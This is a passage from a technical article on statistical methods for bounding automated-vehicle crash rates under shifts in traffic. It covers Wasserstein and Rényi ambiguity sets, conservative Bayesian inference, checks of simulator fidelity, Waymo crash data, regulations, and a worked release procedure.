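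Neither of the method's two test problems involved driving. The first used a wedge-shaped target set in two dimensions, a radius of 0.001 and 10 million draws. With the tip of the wedge at 5, the estimated worst case was 3.08 in a million. The estimate's 95% relative error was 0.04%, compared with 20% for ordinary simulation and 0.07% for exponential twisting, a standard form of importance sampling. The variance was 221,000 times smaller than in ordinary simulation, and the method was 25,000 times as efficient after allowing for its longer computing time. With the tip at 2, where the event is fairly common, it was only 3.7 times as efficient.

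The second problem was to estimate the probability of a large loss on a portfolio of options on five assets. In the rarest case, the new method was 30,000 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, and exponential twisting was 19,000 times as efficient, so most of the gain came from importance sampling in general. Across both problems, the new method reduced the variance by a further factor of 1.5 to 4.5.

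The wedge problem also shows how quickly the bound loosens as the event becomes rarer. By direct calculation, the nominal probability is about 1.35 in a thousand with the tip at 2 and 8.5 in a billion with the tip at 5. With the same small radius, the bound is 1.8 times the nominal probability in the first case and about 360 times in the second.

Real crash sets may not be convex. A vehicle that mishandles both hard cut-ins and scooters has two separate regions of crashes, with safe scenarios between them. The result about the enlarged set still holds, but the sampler draws only from one side of traffic and may miss the second region. In the normal example, if the vehicle also crashed below −5, the true worst case would be 3.2 in a thousand, but the sampler would return 2.7. Traffic also may not be normally distributed; the Michigan lane-change study used exponential and Pareto curves. Ahn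 and colleagues expect the method to extend to distributions with a similar elliptical shape, but have not verified its performance on them.

The sampler also needs the distance from each scenario to the nearest crash, but a driving simulator outputs only whether the vehicle crashed. The tester would have to search for the nearest crash or use a model of the crash set. Using the deliberately enlarged set from Deep-PrAE would keep the result an upper bound, because enlarging the crash set cannot lower the worst case. However, the enlarged set may not be convex.

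### Can such a bound certify a vehicle?

At one closing cut-in per 7.64 miles, the nominal probability in the normal example corresponds to one crash per 27 million miles. The worst case corresponds to one per 2,900 miles, compared with the human average of one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles. At this radius, the bound depends much more on the radius than on the vehicle's safety. Doubling the crash threshold from 5 to 10 standard deviations makes crashes practically impossible under p0, yet the bound improves only to one crash per 30,000 miles. Matching the human average would require a threshold at least 26 standard deviations from the mean.

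A tester can instead ask how small the radius must be for the bound to be useful. In the same example, a radius of only 0.000045 allows the crash probability to double. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means, so the tester would have to know the mean severity at least that precisely. The standard error of a mean estimated from n encounters is 1/√n here, so this requirement alone takes about 500 million recorded encounters. A tester therefore cannot use an unrestricted Wasserstein bound to certify a very low crash rate from realistic amounts of traffic data, though the bound can be informative for more common events, such as moderate near misses.

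### Choosing a radius from data

Statisticians have formulas for a radius that contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give one for a single variable with a limited range:

radius = (1/m) × √(ln(2/β) / (2K))

K is the number of recordings, 1 − β is the confidence, and m is the lowest value of the density anywhere in the range. This version of the distance limits the largest move instead of the average one. With the 173,692 closing lane changes from the Michigan study and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0033. But the density is very low where crashes happen, so m is tiny. For a normal distribution cut off at 5 standard deviations on each side, m is about 0.0000015, and the formula gives a radius of 2,200 standard deviations, although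 the whole range is only 10 standard deviations wide.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that such constants are conservative and that testers can rarely compute them. In practice, people tune the radius, so they lose the guarantee and the radius reflects how cautious they want to be. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), a larger radius made a simulated robot safer around obstacles, but the robot relied more on its backup controller and took longer to reach its goal.

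These formulas also cover only the error from limited data. To allow for later changes in traffic, a developer could look at how much traffic has changed before. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains a model to predict a suitable radius and calibrates it with a split-conformal procedure, which checks predictions against cases held back from training. A simple version for traffic would measure the distance between traffic in successive periods. If a developer has measured 19 such changes and the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the largest of the 19. That assumption could fail in the first winter of service or when scooters arrive.

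Measured distances are also too imprecise to give useful bounds on rare crashes. The means of two samples of 10,000 encounters from unchanged traffic typically differ by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the measured distance is usually at least that large. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case crash probability in the normal example is 92 in a million, 320 times the nominal probability.

Total variation distance is even less suitable. Lu and colleagues found a distance of at least 0.07 between different weeks in one region. An ambiguity set of that size includes traffic in which 7% of encounters end in a crash.

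### Limiting what traffic can do

Defenders of worst-case bounds can reply that most of these distributions are absurd. In the normal example, the worst one moves every encounter between 2.8 and 5 exactly to the edge of the crash set, which no change in driving habits would do. A tester who excludes such distributions gets a much tighter bound.

One option is to penalise large increases in density more heavily. Rényi divergences do this by averaging a power α of the ratio p(x)/p0(x) over traffic under p0:

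D_α = ln(average of (p(x)/p0(x))^α) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes relative entropy. The table shows several ambiguity sets applied to the normal example, each just large enough to include a shift of the whole distribution by 0.1.

| Ambiguity set | Worst case per million encounters | Multiple of nominal probability |
|---|---|---|
| No encounter moves by more than 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| Only normal distributions, Wasserstein distance up to 0.1 | 2.9 | 10 |
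| Rényi divergence, α = 5 | 3.7 | 13 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | 54 | 190 |
| Relative entropy | 730 | 2,500 |
| Any distribution, Wasserstein distance up to 0.1 | 2,670 | 9,300 |

All six sets allow the same simple shift, but their worst cases differ by a factor of more than 5,000. The choice of set therefore matters at least as much as the radius.

Blanchet and Murthy's work on extremes explains part of this difference. A set based on relative entropy contains distributions with far heavier tails than p0, however small the radius. With a Rényi divergence, a light tail such as the normal distribution's stays light, and a power law with exponent b becomes one with exponent b(α − 1)/α. An exponent of 3 falls to 2.4 for α = 5 and to 1.5 for α = 2. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing α so that the worst tail matches the confidence interval for the tail's estimated heaviness, which bases at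 least part of the choice on data.

Under the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case tail for heavy-tailed models depends on the radius and on how the distance measures the movement of probability, but not on how heavy the original tail was. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) proves this result.

A tester can also restrict changes to particular variables. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) allows an infinite transport cost for some moves, which fixes the distribution of a chosen variable. *Path-Space Model Risk* sets separate limits for several kinds of move. For example, a developer could hold the mix of road types fixed and allow a small change in speeds and a larger one in gaps.

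Restricting the tail's shape may help less than it seems to. Birghila and colleagues describe Lam and Mottet's method, which assumes only that the tail density is convex, meaning that it falls ever more gently. Suppose the tester knows the normal density exactly up to a severity of 3. The probability of a severity above 3 is 1,350 in a million, and without further assumptions all of it could lie beyond 5. Convexity keeps the density from falling below its tangent at 3, so at least 739 in a million must lie between 3 and 5. At most 611 in a million can then lie beyond 5, which is still 2,100 times the nominal probability.

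Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds, but the bounds fail if the assumptions are wrong. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) reports upper bounds from the peaks-over-threshold method, which fits a generalized Pareto curve to the largest values. For a true probability of 0.5% in gamma-distributed data, the average bound ranged from 7% below the true value to 18% above it, depending on which part of the tail the method estimated. The bounds covered the true value in only 65% to 91% of trials. The reduction to ten times the nominal probability in the table also depends on an assumption, that traffic remains normally distributed far into the tail, where few recordings exist to check it.

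### A bound for different mixes of tests and use

Engineers of nuclear protection systems face a similar problem and have a bound that doesn't require a distance between distributions. These systems shut down a reactor after events such as a loss of pressure. For the Sizewell B power station in Britain, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. The standard calculation assumes that tests contain the same mix of events as real operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) derives a bound without this assumption.

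They divide demands into classes that do not overlap, and they assume that test runs are independent, that the tester recognises every failure, and that none occurred. The failure probability within each class must also be the same in testing and in use. If class i had nᵢ tests and makes up a share pᵢ of demands in operation, then with confidence 1 − α (where α now stands for the allowed error)

failure probability ≤ largest value of (pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

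If class i fails with probability qᵢ, the probability of seeing no failures is at most exp(−Σ qᵢnᵢ). Ruling out failure probabilities that would make this result less likely than α limits Σ qᵢnᵢ to at most ln(1/α). The overall failure probability, Σ pᵢqᵢ, is then highest when all the remaining risk lies in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, pᵢ. The formula never gives too low a bound, and it is reasonably tight if that class had at least ln(1/α) tests (3 for 95% confidence and 5 for 99%).

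Suppose a vehicle completes 3,000 simulated cut-ins, 2,970 ordinary and 30 hard, without a crash. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3.0.

| Hard cut-ins in traffic | Hard cut-ins tested | Ordinary: pᵢ/nᵢ | Hard: pᵢ/nᵢ | Bound on crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 30 | 0.00032 | 0.00167 | 5.0 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 150 | 0.00032 | 0.00033 | 1.0 in 1,000 |

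When hard cut-ins become five times as common, the bound becomes five times as high. The 3,000 tests then give the same bound as 600 tests that match the new traffic mix. Running 120 more hard cut-in tests, a 4% increase in the total, restores the original bound. A developer can run these extra tests before traffic changes, so that the original bound holds for any share of hard cut-ins up to 5%.

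Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests across five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,000. The exact bound, which they calculated numerically, is 40 in 1,000. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives only 2 in 1,000, which is dangerously low. Adding 300 tests to every class, which increases the total by 50%, keeps the original bound valid as long as no class grows by more than ten percentage points.

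A developer who knows nothing about the traffic mix can test each class as though it made up all traffic. Bounding the crash rate at one in 1,000 then takes about 3,000 crash-free tests per class, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 3 million. A simulator can produce rare classes as easily as common ones, so this may be feasible for a few dozen classes.

The formula does not apply to a vehicle that crashes during the tests. In the nuclear setting, engineers correct the software and start the tests again. A developer who accepts a small crash rate can instead estimate an upper limit for the crash probability in each class and find the mix of classes that gives the highest crash rate. In the earlier made-up example, the system crashes in two thirds of hard cut-ins, which are one in 100,000 of all cut-ins. If that share can at most triple, the worst case is 20 crashes per million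 cut-ins. This is also a worst case over an ambiguity set, but the developer defines the set by ranges for quantities that a fleet can count.

### What each bound requires

| Bound | Knowledge of the vehicle | Knowledge of the new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy or Rényi divergence | Crash probability under p0 | A limit on the distance from p0, and no scenarios that are impossible under p0 |
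| Wasserstein distance | Distance from any scenario to the nearest crash | A limit on the distance from p0, and a scale for comparing scenarios |
| Bishop and Povyakalo | Tests without a crash in every class | The share of each class or an upper limit on it, and an unchanged mix within each class |

The last condition is the main weakness of classes. Suppose the tester in the normal example puts all encounters with a severity above 3 into one class. If the standard deviation of severity rises by 10%, that class becomes 2.4 times as common, but crashes become 9.6 times as common, because encounters within the class also become more severe. A tester who corrects only the class's share of encounters would miss three quarters of the new crash rate. Narrower classes reduce this error, but each needs its own tests and its own estimate of how common it may become. A Wasserstein set covers changes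 within classes, but gives the very high bounds above.

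## Checking the estimate against road driving after release

Once a vehicle is on the road, its crashes reflect today's traffic, the real sensors and the current software. A simulated crash rate may be wrong about any of these. Suppose simulation predicts 0.9 cut-in crashes per million miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles should have about nine. If the prediction is right, the fleet will have fifteen or more only about 4% of the time, so a count that high suggests the predicted rate is too low. But the count doesn't show whether the cause is the simulator, the traffic model or a software update.

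### How many crash-free miles are enough

If crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives the number of crash-free miles that support the bound r with 95% confidence:

n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

The average American driver crashes once per 530,000 miles. It takes about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle crashes no more often than that. A vehicle that crashes more often would complete this distance without a crash at most 5% of the time. For fatalities, which occur at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the same test takes 275 million miles without a fatality, according to a RAND Corporation study.

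Safe vehicles often fail this test too. A vehicle that crashes half as often as the average driver has only a 22% chance of completing the 1.6 million miles without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If the fleet has one crash, the developer needs about 2.5 million miles to establish the same bound.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. If 2% of the 1.6 million miles were on wet roads, the fleet drove 32,000 wet miles, which rules out only wet-road crash rates above one per 11,000 miles. If winter raises the wet share to 20%, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for changed mixes rises tenfold to one crash per 53,000 miles. Miles driven on city streets provide no bound for freeways.

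### Combining road miles with earlier evidence

A developer usually has other evidence that a vehicle is safe before release, such as simulation results. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with road driving by assigning a probability to every possible crash rate before the driving starts, then updating these probabilities as miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when there are no crashes.

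Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others, asks for much less. The assessor states one or two beliefs, and the method finds the distribution consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to fatality rates. (A different Zhao led the Michigan lane-change study.) The main belief is a probability θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal ε, here a hundredth of the human fatality rate. After n fatality-free miles, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below a less demanding bound p is

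θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

In this worst case, a good vehicle only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just above p, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable vehicle. An assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with θ = 0.1 needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

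One fatality greatly increases the mileage needed to support a given bound. With θ = 0.9, a bound of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles then requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion in a standard Bayesian analysis that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. No amount of driving can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

Zhao and colleagues list simulation as a possible source of θ, along with verification of simpler safety systems that can stop the car. But a simulated rate with a 95% confidence interval below the goal does not justify θ = 0.95, because the interval does not account for simulator error or later changes in traffic. If the simulation used outdated traffic conditions, the developer's starting belief is too strong, and the calculation gives too few required road miles.

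### How far past driving supports future driving

An operator may care less about the exact rate than about getting through the next few months without a serious mishap. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further driving a mishap-free record supports. In the simplest version, the assessor believes with probability P that the driving system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If the fleet has already driven T miles without one, the probability of a mishap in the next kT miles is at most the largest value, for y between 0 and 1, of

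(1 − P)(y − y^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)y)

Here y is the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past miles without a mishap. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the maximum is 6%, reached when y is about 0.7. It falls there because a much worse system would probably have had a mishap already, and a much better one would be unlikely to have one soon. A million mishap-free miles therefore give at least 94% confidence that the next five million will also be mishap-free. With P = 0.5, they give 95% confidence for only about 200,000 more.

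A growing fleet uses up these miles faster. If the fleet stays the same size and k = 5, one safe year supports five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, one safe year supports only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 more. In one example, doubling production after five years cuts the supported period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

Bishop and colleagues find it plausible to believe that a simple vehicle in a factory or mine is fault-free, but not that a car on public roads is. For cars, the assessor can instead believe that the mishap probability is below some very small value, which works if the future period is short enough for that value to be negligible. The argument fails after a single mishap. The vehicle and the way people use it must also stay the same, so for cars with frequent updates the calculation covers only the time between updates.

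### Carrying evidence over to a new city, season or version

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but not worthless. They propose instead stating a probability φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

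Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a vehicle has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers there. The number of miles needed to show the same in City B depends strongly on φ.

| Confidence that City B is no worse than City A | Fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

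The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed in City A, where testing started with no driving evidence. In City A, the assessor was 90% confident from the start that the vehicle met the engineering goal, whereas for City B the only stated belief is the comparison with City A. Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in City A increase the miles needed in City B, because the stated beliefs allow a worst case in which City A is exceptionally safe and City B is not.

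The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old version as A and the new one as B. A record of steady improvement cannot replace road miles driven with the new version. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted trend models to 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from a Waymo test car. After adjustment, the models predicted the distance to the next disengagement fairly well. But if the latest update had made the car much worse, their predictions would not have reflected this until the next disengagement.

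Testing a vehicle in harder conditions than it will meet in service can justify a high φ. For example, a developer might test with more hard cut-ins than the vehicle will meet in service, while keeping the mix within each type of cut-in the same. If the vehicle crashes more often in the types the developer considers hard, its crash probability in service cannot exceed that in testing, whatever the exact probability for each type. Salako and colleagues still allow for some doubt, because the developer may have misjudged which types are hard.

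Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a move from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. They set φ at 90% because adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. That fall supports the belief but isn't enough to derive the 90% figure, and summer may bring more cyclists or low sun. The same figures would count against reusing summer evidence in winter.

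### Comparing simulated and real outcomes

Road driving can also show whether the simulator is accurate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, proposes a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, with a stated confidence, its estimated failure probability is within a chosen tolerance of the estimate from real driving. If it fails, the tester runs more simulations, then improves the simulator, and as a last resort reports the smallest tolerance the simulator can meet. After release, the tester repeats the check as road data accumulate.

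In the paper's made-up example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence 95%.

| Test | Near misses | Rate | Probability of agreement within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | – |
| First simulation | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| More runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The tester then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulated rate. The simulator is known to match the real rate only to within 2 points, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

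Agreement between simulated and real rates in one period may not last into the next. Suppose near misses really occur in 2% of encounters on dry roads and 16% on wet ones, while the simulator gives 3% and 7%. If 10% of encounters are on wet roads, both overall rates are 3.4%, because the simulator's overestimate on dry roads cancels its underestimate on wet ones. If the wet share rises to 40%, with no change to the simulator or the vehicle, the errors no longer cancel, and the real rate is 7.6% while the simulated rate is 4.6%.

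Checking each condition separately prevents this. If the simulator is within 2 points on both dry and wet roads, it is within 2 points for any mix of the two, as long as the traffic within each condition stays the same. Separate checks need more road data. Of 500 road scenarios, only about 50 would be wet, so the wet near-miss rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes more than 1,300 wet scenarios.

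The comparison is much weaker for crashes. With 500 road encounters and a crash probability of 6.7 per million, the tester will almost certainly see no crashes. Simulated rates of 6.7 per million and 670 per million are both within 2 percentage points of zero. According to the paper, small samples usually contain no failures when failures are rare, and relative error often matters more than absolute error. Measuring a real rate of 0.9 crashes per million miles to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 crashes, or 107 million miles.

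### What current fleets show

Companies tend to release automated vehicles first where driving is easy. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, the statistician Feng Guo warns that this biases early safety data and recommends testing the vehicles in scenarios that human drivers commonly face. Later expansion then usually leads to more difficult traffic, so a company cannot argue that its vehicles have already been tested in harder conditions.

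Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to match the conditions in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They filtered a national study's recordings of 33 million miles of everyday driving down to 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes, each described by 48 variables. Their method selects 118 of these cases, including unusual ones, and weights them so that together they resemble the full set. A system's crashes in these cases give a risk score relative to human drivers, where 2.5 means two and a half times the risk.

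The weights correct for the choice of easy roads, but they must be recalculated for a new city or a later year. If none of the 118 cases triggers a type of failure, that type does not affect the score. Qian and colleagues also exclude single-vehicle crashes, partly because they expect automated systems to avoid the human errors that cause most of these crashes.

Other researchers adjust the human benchmark instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises several such studies of Waymo's driverless cars. The most recent, by Teoh and colleagues, found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes, and a later one extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Matching place and time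 removes much of the bias that Goodall found in Tesla's road mix, but it does not show how the cars would perform in cities where they have not driven.

Waymo's crash reports vary greatly between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reports from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates the miles driven in each city. The last column is calculated from those figures.

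| City | Reports | Estimated million miles | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.2 |

These rates include many minor contacts. The paper also splits the miles among cities by their shares of all miles up to December 2025, which probably understates recent driving in newer markets such as Austin and makes their rates look too high. Still, chance alone cannot explain why San Francisco's rate is 2.4 times Phoenix's. The overall rate is 5.6 reports per million miles. If the miles were split equally among the four cities and each city's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 6.8, or 22% higher.

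Jang compares types of crash, which doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, with a ratio of 0.23 to 0.46 between the two shares. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. A developer could compare simulated and real crashes in the same way, and a clear mismatch would show which part of the simulation to examine. But the shares would stay the same if every type of crash doubled, so this comparison can't check the overall crash rate.

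Raw counts from the federal reports can also distort such comparisons. Operators often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving, even when the damage is slight. Only the automated vehicle needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed it in 159. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, which explains about 42% of the difference between how often their crashes and human drivers' crashes caused injuries. A simulated injury rate for occupied cars would therefore look too high next to the raw reports.

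### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping and binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they validate it against physical tests, and they must monitor safety-relevant incidents after release. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires an assessment of the simulation tools' credibility and regular reports from vehicles in service, and it ties approval to a declared operational design domain.

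Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, provides for authorising vehicles and monitoring them in use, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In the United States, the road safety agency's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes, including many too minor for a police report. Because only a few operators publish their mileage, outsiders often cannot calculate crash rates from these reports.

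Safety standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty components, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO 21448 also calls for safety activities during operation. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to artificial intelligence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, encourages using operating experience as evidence.

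Neither these laws, as adopted, nor the standards set a statistical trigger for recomputing a simulated crash rate. UL 4600 comes closest. It calls for developers to track safety indicators against thresholds, but developers choose the thresholds themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that existing frameworks do not specify how much weight to give old evidence after a change.

### A worked release

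A developer therefore has to write its own procedure. The following made-up example uses the cut-in figures from the Michigan lane-change study.

1. **Limited area.** The developer releases 100 cars in one district, each driving 150 miles a day, with a single software version.
2. **Stated assumptions.** Simulation gives 0.9 cut-in crashes per million miles, based on one closing cut-in per 7.64 miles and 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins. The developer sets a limit of 1.5 before release and states that at most 10% of driving will be on wet roads.
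3. **Monitored variables.** The cars record cut-ins per mile, gaps and closing speeds at the lane marking, road surface, types of road user, near misses and crashes.
4. **Trigger.** The developer counts cut-ins so sharp that only one in 10,000 reached that level in the original traffic data. It expects ten in 51 days of driving and re-estimates the crash rate if there are sixteen or more. A serious crash, a software update, a new kind of road user or a wet share above 10% also triggers a new estimate.
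5. **Re-estimate.** The developer fits a new traffic distribution, reweights the stored runs and simulates whatever they do not cover. After a software update, it runs the scenarios again.

The logs should record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that without this detail, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A developer that checks the count every day instead of once per period needs a sequential test.

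The method of Bishop and colleagues can help the developer decide how far to extend the release. After 33 days, the fleet has driven about 500,000 miles. Suppose it has had no serious crash and the developer was 90% confident beforehand that the risk of one was negligible. The record supports another 2.5 million miles with 94% confidence, which is 167 days for 100 cars or 83 days for 200. If the developer was only 50% confident beforehand, the record supports about 100,000 miles, or one week for 100 cars.

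Suppose the cars record 20 sharp cut-ins in the first 51 days instead of ten. The crash count would be weak evidence, since even at twice the original rate there is a 26% chance of no cut-in crash in that time. If severity has a power-law tail and only its scale has grown, the crash rate has doubled to about 1.8 per million miles. If severity is exponential and its mean has risen, the rate is about 2.1. Both rates exceed the limit of 1.5.

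The 95% interval for a count of 20 still runs from about 12 to 31, so even under the milder assumption the crash rate could be between 1.1 and 2.7. The developer stops expanding, withdraws the cars from the roads where most of the sharp cut-ins happened, and collects more data. If the new estimate for the smaller area is below the limit, the developer uses the new traffic distribution as p0 for the next stage and recalculates the expected counts and triggers from it.
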